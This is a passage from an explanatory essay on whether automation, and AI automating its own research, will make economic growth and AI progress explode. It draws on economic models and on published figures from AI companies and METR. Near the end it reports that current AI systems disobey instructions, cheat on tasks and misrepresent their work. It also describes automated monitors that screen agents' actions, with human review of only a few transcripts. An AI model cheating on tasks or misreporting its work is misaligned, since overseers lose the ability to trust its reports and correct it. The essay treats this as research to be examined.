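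Pointing out the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed, doesn't answer this, because machines could do all the work even if the amount were unlimited. People might keep some of it if machines were scarce and their owners preferred to use them for something more valuable, but wages could then be very low.

So far, new tasks have absorbed labour because people were better at them than machines. We would expect this history whether or not machines will one day be able to do research, so it is weak evidence against step 4.

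### How little went into research

Research is one of the occupations that grew as farming shrank, but it took very few of the workers. Researchers make up roughly 1 per cent of American employment, according to international statistics. Averaged over all workers, that is about 23 minutes of a 38.5-hour week. On the rough calculation above, better technology since 1929 has saved 42 hours a week. Today's entire research effort would account for less than 1 per cent of that saving, even if nobody had done any research in 1929.

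Even a small share of the saved labour can increase research greatly, because so few people worked in research to begin with. For example, if one worker in a thousand had been a researcher, moving another nine in every thousand into research would have increased research effort tenfold. The chip industry increased its research effort 18-fold while employing only a tiny part of the workforce.

For every hundred American workers, farming released 44 and research took about one, which suggests that a shortage of spare workers was not what held research back. Firms and governments could have hired many more researchers if they had thought it worth paying for, although not every former farm worker could have done the job. So saving more labour on farms and in factories would probably not increase research much on its own.

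Step 3 has some support from a less direct effect. Machines made products cheaper, which enlarged the markets for them and gave firms a better reason to pay for the next improvement. An invention that saves a minute of work on every yard of cloth is worth a hundred times as much when people buy a hundred times as many yards. But firms still had to find people who could make the improvements.

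## The United States economy since 1950: automation without faster growth

If automation by itself made growth faster, we would expect growth in the United States to have risen since 1950. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. Yet Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Step 5 of the trend argument therefore did not follow, even though steps 2 and 3 held.

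Jones and Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, estimate that automation accounts for most of the growth in American productivity since 1950, and that firms had to keep automating new tasks just to keep growth at its old pace. (Jones also worked on the study of research productivity in computer chips.)

### When a firm automates a task

In their model, firms produce output by completing a large number of tasks. Either people or machines can do each task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. It uses a machine when

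$$\frac{\psi_k}{r} \geq \frac{\psi_\ell}{w}$$

Here ψₖ is how much of the task one unit of capital can do, r is the cost of renting that unit, ψₗ is how much of the task one worker can do, and w is the wage. The factory owners Marx described made the same comparison between the cost of a machine and the wages it saved.

Suppose a clerk checks invoices for $2 each. A machine could do it for $2.10, and its cost falls by 3.5 per cent a year while the clerk's stays the same. After two years the machine can do it for $1.96 and the firm switches, but it saves only 4 cents per invoice. Twenty years after the start, the machine's cost is $1.03 and the saving is 97 cents.

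Firms automate a task when using a machine costs about as much as using a worker, so the switch itself adds almost nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving at the task and a worker mostly would not. Jones and Tonetti therefore accept "zero" as one correct answer to the question of how much growth comes from automation. They compare it to asking how much growth comes from new companies. The answer is very little if one counts only each company's first year, but nearly all of it if one counts everything that companies founded since 1900 went on to do.

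### What infinite software would be worth

Cheaper machines help the whole economy only as far as the tasks they do can substitute for other tasks. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms shift towards one task when it becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3, so if a task becomes 10 per cent cheaper, firms use only about 3 per cent more of it and spend a smaller share of their money on it. At any value below 1, the tasks are weak links, so even an infinite amount of one task leaves output finite.

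Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. If AI made software infinitely productive at everything it does today, and nothing else changed, the economy would become about 2 per cent richer, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as for a job whose stages are done one after another. If the job takes 100 hours and software accounts for 2 of them, infinitely fast software cuts it to 98 hours, so a firm can do 100/98 times as many jobs in the same time.

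For other elasticities, the gain is

$$\frac{\text{new output}}{\text{old output}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where s is the share of costs that goes to the perfected tasks and σ is the elasticity. The table shows how many times its old size the economy would be:

| Share of costs perfected | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
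| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The middle row uses Jones and Tonetti's rough assumption that half of all pay goes to work that people could do remotely on a computer. With an elasticity of 0.3, infinitely good AI for all of that work would make the economy only about a fifth larger. With an elasticity of 1 or more, infinitely good AI for even a single task would make output infinite.

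Much therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti rely instead on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which average 0.3 in one survey of the literature and range from 0.4 to 0.7 in more recent studies. They treat these estimates as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look like better substitutes than the tasks are.

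The software example also leaves out that infinitely good software would probably take over tasks that people do now, and that it would speed up research. The 2 per cent is a reasonable estimate of what perfect software would add in its present uses, but it is a poor guide to the effect of an AI that also starts doing the work people do now.

Radiology shows how weak links can protect workers in the meantime. In a May 2026 talk, Jones recalled that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had argued in 2016 for an end to training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. They also do work other than reading scans, and that work becomes more valuable when a machine helps with the scans.

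### Why computers earn a smaller share of income

Jones and Tonetti's most direct evidence for weak links comes from computers. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as chips improved. The share of private-business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but since 2000 it has fallen to 3.0 per cent. Firms use far more computing than they did, but its price has fallen faster than their use has grown.

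The rise in the 1990s also fits the model. Better machines reduce the share by making existing tasks cheaper, while automation increases it by giving machines new tasks. The effect of automation was probably stronger when desktop computers were first spreading through firms. If AI is now taking over tasks unusually quickly, we would expect the share to rise again. Jones and Tonetti used figures released in December 2024, which is too early to test this.

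### Using ChatGPT to date automation

Official statistics cover output, wages and capital, but not how much better machines have become at particular tasks, so Jones and Tonetti work this out by subtraction.

The analysis starts with labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per worker adjusted for labour's share of income. In private business it grew by 2.3 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. This growth may have come from people getting better at their tasks, or from improvements unrelated to automation, such as better-quality products. Automation also raises labour-augmenting productivity, because the same number of workers have fewer tasks to cover and each remaining task gets more labour.

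The size of this last effect depends on the automation rate, the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti put the rate at 1.7 per cent. Dividing that rate by one minus the elasticity, or 0.7, gives an effect of about 2.4 per cent a year. This is slightly more than the whole increase, which leaves about −0.1 per cent for better workers and everything else.

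Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and more capital don't explain, grew by 1.2 per cent a year. If other sources contributed about −0.1, improving machines must have contributed the rest. Their improvement counts only in proportion to capital's share of income, which averaged 35 per cent, so

$$1.2\% \approx -0.1\% + 0.35 \times 3.6\%$$

Machines therefore improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. The gap was at least 3.2 points in each of the five industries that Jones and Tonetti also examined. It is plausible that people hardly improved, because the statistics account for better education separately, and a graduate today without a computer is probably not much faster at inverting a matrix than a graduate in 1950.

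These figures are minimums if the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation by roboticist Hans Moravec that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. A machine can almost instantly do a calculation that would take a person hours. But cleaning and nursing also take a great deal of human labour and are still done mostly by people, so the assumption could be wrong. Jones and Tonetti say future research could test it.

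The automation rate is a larger worry because it comes from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti used after considering hiring research assistants to read the history of each industry. The tool drew up lists of a hundred or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that firms already needed in 1950. It then estimated what percentage of each task machines did at various dates. The average for private business was 33 per cent in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023.

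Jones and Tonetti call this their "heroic measurement", and they plan to repeat it many times to find the margin of error. Their published instructions for the car industry still ask ChatGPT what fraction of farms had automated each task. If the true figure for 2023 were 64 per cent instead of 81, the automation rate would be half as high. I doubt that any two historians would agree to within 17 percentage points on the share of American tasks that machines do. When Jones and Tonetti tested half the rate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business fell from 3.6 points to 0.1. Machines might still have improved much faster than people, but this method could no longer show it.

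### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. They assume that machines improve as fast as they actually did, but that firms can use them only for tasks already automated in 1950. In this calculation, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Productivity would have risen by about 12 per cent instead of 140 per cent.

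The reason, as in the software example, is that making a task cheaper is worth very little once it takes up almost none of the budget. Better machines would have made the old tasks so cheap that firms would have spent almost nothing on them. Capital's share of income would have fallen to practically zero by 2023, whereas it rose to 42 per cent.

| Sector | Machines' lead over people (points a year) | Productivity growth (% a year) | Growth lost |
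|---|---|---|---|
| *Frozen in 1950* | | | |
| Private business | 3.6 | 1.2 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.2 | 3.3 | 28% |
| *Frozen in 1987* | | | |
| Computers | 9.5 | 12.8 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 5.5 | 1.7 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 8.5 | 1.7 | 50% |
| Software | 3.8 | 1.8 | 50% |

Most of the individual industries lose less, mainly because the freeze starts 37 years later and has less time to take effect. Computers automated fastest of the industries in the table but lose the smallest share of their growth, because most of their improvement came from other sources.

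The 87 per cent estimate is very uncertain. It falls to 57 per cent with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 per cent with 0.5, the value Jones and Tonetti still used for their main estimate in slides from January 2026. A loss of more than 100 per cent means that productivity would have fallen without new automation, so workers, or the rest of the economy, would have to have been getting worse for seventy years. This is hard to believe, and it suggests that either the elasticity or ChatGPT's automation rate was too high. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts automation's contribution at around half. The calculation also assumes that engineers would have improved the machines just as quickly even if the machines had far fewer uses, which seems unlikely.

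### Why steady automation gives steady growth

The automation rate can explain why more automation didn't bring faster growth, even if automation was important. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, but the number of remaining tasks kept shrinking. In 1950 people still did 67 of every hundred tasks, so machines took over a little more than one a year. By 2023 people did only 19, so machines took over about a third of a task a year.

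Each newly automated task raises productivity more when fewer are left, because the freed workers move to a smaller set of bottlenecks. But if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the number of newly automated tasks falls. In the model these two effects cancel out, and labour-augmenting productivity grows at a constant 2.4 per cent a year. Growth speeds up only if the fraction rises. It was fairly stable after 1950 and has fallen slightly since 2000. Step 2 can therefore continue until machines do nearly everything without making growth any faster.

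Jones also suggests that automation may have hidden a slowdown. Perhaps electricity, semiconductors and the internet kept growth from falling below 2 per cent, and AI is only the latest invention to do so. This fits the fall in research productivity that he and his colleagues found across the American economy. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

### The condition for explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti built on a model from 2019. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) had already shown that growth can stay steady even with nearly complete automation. The paper started from the economist William Baumol's observation that when some parts of the economy become more productive, the parts that don't improve take up a growing share of spending, as teaching and nursing have done. Growth then depends less on what we do well than on "what is essential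 and yet hard to improve". In the 2019 model, machines take over tasks on a fixed schedule and never get better at them. Jones and Tonetti make both the pace of automation and the machines' improvement depend on research.

Aghion, Jones and Jones found that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. More output could then lead to more workers again, as it did before birth rates fell, and growth would not be limited by tasks that only humans can do.

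The effect on growth depends on whether automation is complete. If machines became infinitely good at 95 per cent of tasks and people always had to do the other 5 per cent, the economy would become several times larger, but growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that this rate is 0.5 per cent a year, so almost complete automation would eventually leave growth slower than it is today.

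### Two simulations

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti used a model in which automation leads to new ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. They ran it twice, with different assumptions about how quickly machines improve.

In the first simulation, machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 points a year. Growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

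In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as they did in the computer industry, where the lead was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. In a later run Jones presented in May, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

The model has a measure of feedback that works like p in the growth law from the first section. It is 0.95 in the first simulation, below the threshold of 1, and 2.06 in the second, above it. The return on research for the whole economy, about a third, lowers the measure, while the speed at which new ideas improve machines raises it. Each doubling of the stock of ideas produces about four doublings of machine productivity in the first simulation and ten in the second.

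Even a p of 0.95 eventually leads to growth of 19 per cent a year, because the model also includes population growth of 1 per cent, but this takes centuries. With a p of 2.06, a simple formula would give infinite income after 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 years to reach that point, because the last weak links must be removed beforehand.

I wouldn't put much weight on the first simulation falling just short of an explosion, because the data are compatible with growth that explodes and growth that doesn't. In the January version, with the higher elasticity, p was 1.40 and growth did explode, after a very long time. By Jones and Tonetti's rough formula, halving ChatGPT's automation rate would reduce p to about 0.57 and long-run growth to little more than 1 per cent.

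The second simulation is a thought experiment. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent in 2020, about twice the real rate, because nurses' and builders' machines are assumed to be improving as fast as chips already. The simulation shows roughly how long an explosion would take once that assumption became true, but not whether or when that will happen.

### Will the last tasks take decades?

Critics of the model mostly accept its logic and object to its pace. The blogger at Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because robots should match a typical person at general labour around 2030. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that economic growth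 depends on. The elasticity would then matter much less, because the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy rather than human labour.

At the historical rate, the share of tasks done by people, which was 19 per cent in 2023, would take about 40 years to halve. For that share to fall to 1 per cent by 2030, machines would have to take over tasks about 25 times as fast as they have in the past.

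Bayesian Investor expects this on the grounds that AI systems changed about a decade ago from doing single tasks to learning in ways that carry over between tasks. The main evidence offered is that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, as measured by the research organisation METR. Those are mostly computer tasks, so the claim that physical work will follow the same pattern is an extrapolation. Jones gives self-driving cars as a warning, noting that more than 20 years have passed since robot cars completed a desert race in 2005. The criticism of Jones and Tonetti's data is still fair, because their industry figures end between 2017 and 2023 and could hardly show such a change.

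Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model uses a single stock of ideas to improve machines at every task, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where a solution is worth most. This is a good point, although firms had the same incentive during the past seventy years and many bottlenecks remained. Coey also notes that the model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. It therefore can't represent AI research advancing much faster than the rest of the economy, as the singularity thesis describes.

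Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, a kind of labour that companies could increase by spending money. Capital in the model can already fully replace people at a task, so this would change the outcome mainly if digital workers multiplied faster than ordinary machines or could do tasks that machines can't. He acknowledges that proposing such additions is far easier than building a model with them.

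### Forecasts for the next decade

Economists who forecast only the next ten years mostly expect small effects, but their estimates differ by a large factor. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, output would be less than 1 per cent higher on Acemoglu's figure and about 7 per cent higher on theirs. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees with Jones, who expects AI's capabilities to keep growing very rapidly but to have only a modest effect on the economy in the medium term.

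A difference of 0.6 points a year matters to governments and workers, but much less to the singularity thesis. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, machines eventually take over every task and growth explodes. In another, they never take over the last 3 per cent and growth fades. The two versions are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so Acemoglu could be right about this decade in either case.

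### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for warning signs in national statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He argued that computing can set off runaway growth only if it substitutes easily for other inputs. Ever cheaper computing would then take over a growing part of the economy, and the change should appear in several indicators. The last column of the table updates them with Jones and Tonetti's figures:

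| Indicator | Before a singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | No lasting speed-up | Average of 1.2% a year over 1950–2023 |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rising slowly | 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 |
| Computing's share of capital | Rises towards 100% | Rising slowly | Its share of all income fell from 4.3% to 3.0% after 2000 |
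| Wages | Grow faster and faster | No speed-up | Since 2000, about 0.6 points a year slower than output per worker |

(The wage figure follows from the fall in labour's share of income from 67 to 58 per cent.)

Nordhaus also found that capital was not growing ever faster relative to output, and that people were not spending a growing share of their money on the products that were getting cheaper fastest. He concluded that a singularity was not near. Even the indicators that were moving towards one would take roughly a century to reach it. The later figures suggest a similar timescale, since capital's share of income would take about 150 years to reach 100 per cent if it kept rising as it did between 2000 and 2023.

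The rise in capital's share is the best evidence in the table for the trend argument, but capital can gain income for reasons other than automation, such as higher profits or rents. The falling share of computers is evidence against that argument, because it suggests that computing still complements other inputs more than it replaces them.

These tests would probably detect an explosion like the one in Jones and Tonetti's second simulation within a few years, because growth in that simulation is already far above 2 per cent. They are much less useful for a slow start, in which growth barely changes for decades whether or not an explosion follows. They could also miss a fast start in a small industry such as AI research, which employs so few people that machines could take over most of the work before any of these national figures changed.

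## AI companies since 2024: automating the work of AI research

National statistics are too coarse to show whether AI research is being automated, but two AI companies now publish their own figures. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern".

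These figures are the best evidence so far for step 4 of the trend argument, that machines take over the work of improving AI. Step 5 also requires AI to improve faster as a result, which may not happen even if a company automates a lot of its research work.

### From lines of code to the pace of progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. A researcher spends 20 of them writing code, 10 checking it, and 10 deciding what to try and what the results mean. Experiments run on the company's chips for the other 60. Now suppose an AI system writes 90 per cent of the code. Writing the code takes 4 days instead of 20, but there is more of it to check, so checking takes 14 days instead of 10. The project now takes 88 days, so the researcher finishes about 14 per cent more projects a year. If half of the company's progress comes from research and half from buying more computing power, its AI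 progress becomes about 7 per cent faster.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 0% | 90% |
| Time spent writing code, per project | 20 days | 4 days |
| Research output | 100 | 114 |
| Pace of AI progress | 100 | 107 |

The effect would be larger if the company had spare chips. Each project now takes 28 days of the researcher's own time instead of 40, so the same staff could complete 43 per cent more projects by running several at once. The effect would be smaller if the AI's code were harder to check. We therefore can't work out the last row of the table from the first, and most published figures belong in the first two rows.

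### Claude's share of the code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, compared with low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given figures of 90 per cent or more, which include scripts and experimental code. Differences in which code is counted have caused confusion before. When articles reported in 2025 that AI was writing 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this probably wasn't true.

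AI's share of the code can rise without people writing any less. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, the remaining 20 per cent would still be 1.6 times as much as the engineer's entire output in 2024. (People may in fact write far less than that, because the remainder includes code that other programs generate automatically, and Anthropic fails to trace some of Claude's lines.)

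Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When code takes less work to write, people find less valuable uses for it, as they did with cloth when it became cheap. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. The fixes surely helped Anthropic, but it cites them as work that nobody would otherwise have done. Apparently nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so we shouldn't count them as four years of extra research.

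### How much time do people save?

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, since many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

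In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, question framing and coarse answer options. METR also cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge the time AI saves them.

The best-known example is a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They took 246 real tasks from 16 experienced programmers and randomly chose which ones could be done with AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it.

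In METR's follow-up, programmers from the first trial needed about 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though both results were consistent with no effect. By then, many programmers refused to do some of their tasks without AI, presumably those where it helped most, so the trial probably underestimated the time saved. The tools in both trials are now badly out of date, so we can't use the results to estimate how much time AI saves today. The results still show that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower, which is a good reason to treat the fourfold estimate with caution.

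Timed tests avoid this problem. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the code for training a small AI system as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is a large improvement in a year, but the test has a fixed goal and a clear score, and the starting code left a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training.

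### What it means for Claude to lead research

The 26 per cent figure covers much more than code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as one of three kinds of measurement meant to show outsiders how fast AI is developing. The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that divided AI research into over sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5.

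Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. Anthropic rated more than 90 per cent of its AI research at level 3 or 4, and none at level 5. The AI-led share was still only 1 per cent in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, so nearly all of its growth was very recent.

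Anthropic had its own models rate the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. Outsiders can't easily check the ratings, and a model might well take a confident account of finished work as evidence that the work needed little supervision. Sorting work into levels can also make progress look more sudden than it was. If a quarter of the work was just short of level 4 in the spring, a slightly better model could have brought all of it up to level 4 by August.

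The index doesn't measure speed either. If the AI-led 26 per cent of the work had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have been about 35 per cent faster. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up work at level 3, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

Anthropic has automated part of the supervision too. In August, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were working on its main internal platform at any one time. Monitoring software checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second system picked out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. Research would be far slower if people had to read everything the agents did. Automated checks avoid that delay, but they leave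 people with fewer chances to notice when something goes wrong.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as an AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of building one, and it now says it has done so by its own measurements. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

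OpenAI's staff use AI heavily. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. These figures measure how much AI the company uses rather than what the AI accomplishes, so an hour in which an agent finishes a week's work counts the same as an hour in which it makes no progress.

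OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This figure excludes the tasks that agents failed. The results are consistent with OpenAI's claim, since an intern who works under direction can need correcting every day, though the intern still takes up a good deal of its supervisors' time. The four-to-eight-hour tasks are also shorter than the ones in the definition.

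The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown, so the agents don't account for the whole increase. High-level planning remained a very small part of what the agents did. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

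### Choosing what to work on

Those tasks seem to require mostly judgement, or what researchers call taste, about which problems are important, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic tried to measure this using real research sessions. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each to propose the next step. Another Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. The best model's step was judged better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

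Anthropic chose these moments because the human decision was poor. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. The models' overall performance therefore depends on how often researchers choose poorly. If researchers do so at one moment in four, a model with those two success rates would make the better suggestion about 31 per cent of the time. It would be useful to a researcher who is stuck, but it would be a poor replacement for the person in charge of the research.

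AI has done better when people chose the problem. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open question from AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had also written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

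The AI researcher Nathan Lambert would expect this pattern. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that agents are good at improving a single number, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lowering a model's error on a test set does not necessarily make it more useful to people. He estimates that in the later stages of training, the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance accounts for over 90 per cent of the difficulty. He also recalls great excitement about automating the design of machine-learning models during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but says it never changed his job.

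Lambert's second objection is that each additional agent helps less than the one before. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once. Some people can still get more out of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents are also so similar that they tend to propose the same solutions. He therefore expects self-improvement to be real but "lossy", with friction reducing much of the gain from each round. He thinks that, in hindsight, progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

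Lambert's argument about 300 tasks assumes that a person assigns them. Anthropic's agents already delegate hours of work to other agents, so the limit may instead be the agents' ability to come up with tasks worth doing. OpenAI's data on planning suggest that agents still do little of this.

Anthropic also replies that taste may matter less than researchers believe. New ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, people mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is very good at that. Even if Claude never acquires taste, each person can now direct far more work. This is plausible, but Anthropic's experience partly supports Lambert. Human code review has become a bottleneck, and the staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

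### Has AI progress become faster?

All of these arguments are about how much the automation affects the pace of AI progress, the last row of the table. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was going twice as fast as it would have without AI.

Three months later, an outside investigation produced a higher estimate. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reported METR's main conclusion, that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed most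 of the acceleration to AI's own work on AI research. Its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

Anthropic's estimate and METR's could both be right, because they use different baselines. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 60 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would have been 1.4 times the old one. AI has then sped up progress by a factor of about 1.43 (2 divided by 1.4), rather than 2. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated six weeks before METR's report that the speed-up was at least 1.5.

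Part of the evidence for the doubling comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. On their own, the models Anthropic has released could fit an unchanged trend with one jump at Mythos Preview. Including the unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace and makes that reading hard to defend. But a point on the index has no natural size, so "twice as fast" depends on how Epoch built the scale.

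Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been particularly useful for judging whether the acceleration can continue. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The conclusion is considerably more credible than a company's assessment of itself, but others can't yet reproduce it.

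If the estimate is correct, AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, which the historical cases could not show. But a single doubling of the pace could be the start of a runaway process or a one-time gain from automating the easier tasks. thezvi mentions that a naive extrapolation would lead to full self-improvement in less than a year. That extrapolation assumes the pace will keep rising, based on only one observed change.

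### Why the effect could still grow

Some of the disagreement about whether AI is "recursively" improving itself is about what the term means. In notes on the paper they co-wrote with Cunningham and others, two METR researchers point out that some people use it for any feedback from better AI to AI research. Others use it only when the feedback makes growth faster than exponential, or only when AI needs no human help at all. Recursive self-improvement has clearly started under the first definition but not under the last, and people who use these two definitions could agree about every figure that Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

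There are good reasons to expect a delay between automating AI research and faster progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a training run can take three months or more. Research that Claude led in August could therefore not have contributed much to models that Anthropic was already using that month. Most of the gains from automating a task also come after the switch from people to machines, as Jones and Tonetti found for machines in general. METR pointed out in its review of Anthropic's risk report that AI research could become substantially faster long before AI does all of it.

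Chan and colleagues think that the gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and mention tentative extrapolations in which it completes months-long projects by mid-2028. The group includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the work first-hand but also have an interest in its success. They acknowledge that today's systems still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

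To show how much a larger research workforce could matter, they ask what would happen if there were ten times fewer human researchers, or if they worked ten times more slowly. AI progress would probably slow dramatically, but that doesn't tell us how much ten times more research labour would add. A restaurant with ten cooks would serve far fewer meals if it lost nine of them, but if it hired ninety more, it would soon run out of stoves. AI research would similarly be limited by the number of chips available to run experiments.

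The METR researchers consider whether shortages of computing power for experiments, computing power for training, or data could make an acceleration fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so METR "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Figures on how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems would help, and Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring companies to report them to governments and outside auditors. Without these figures, outsiders may lack evidence of bottlenecks only because the companies haven't shared it.

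### The pauses of 2026

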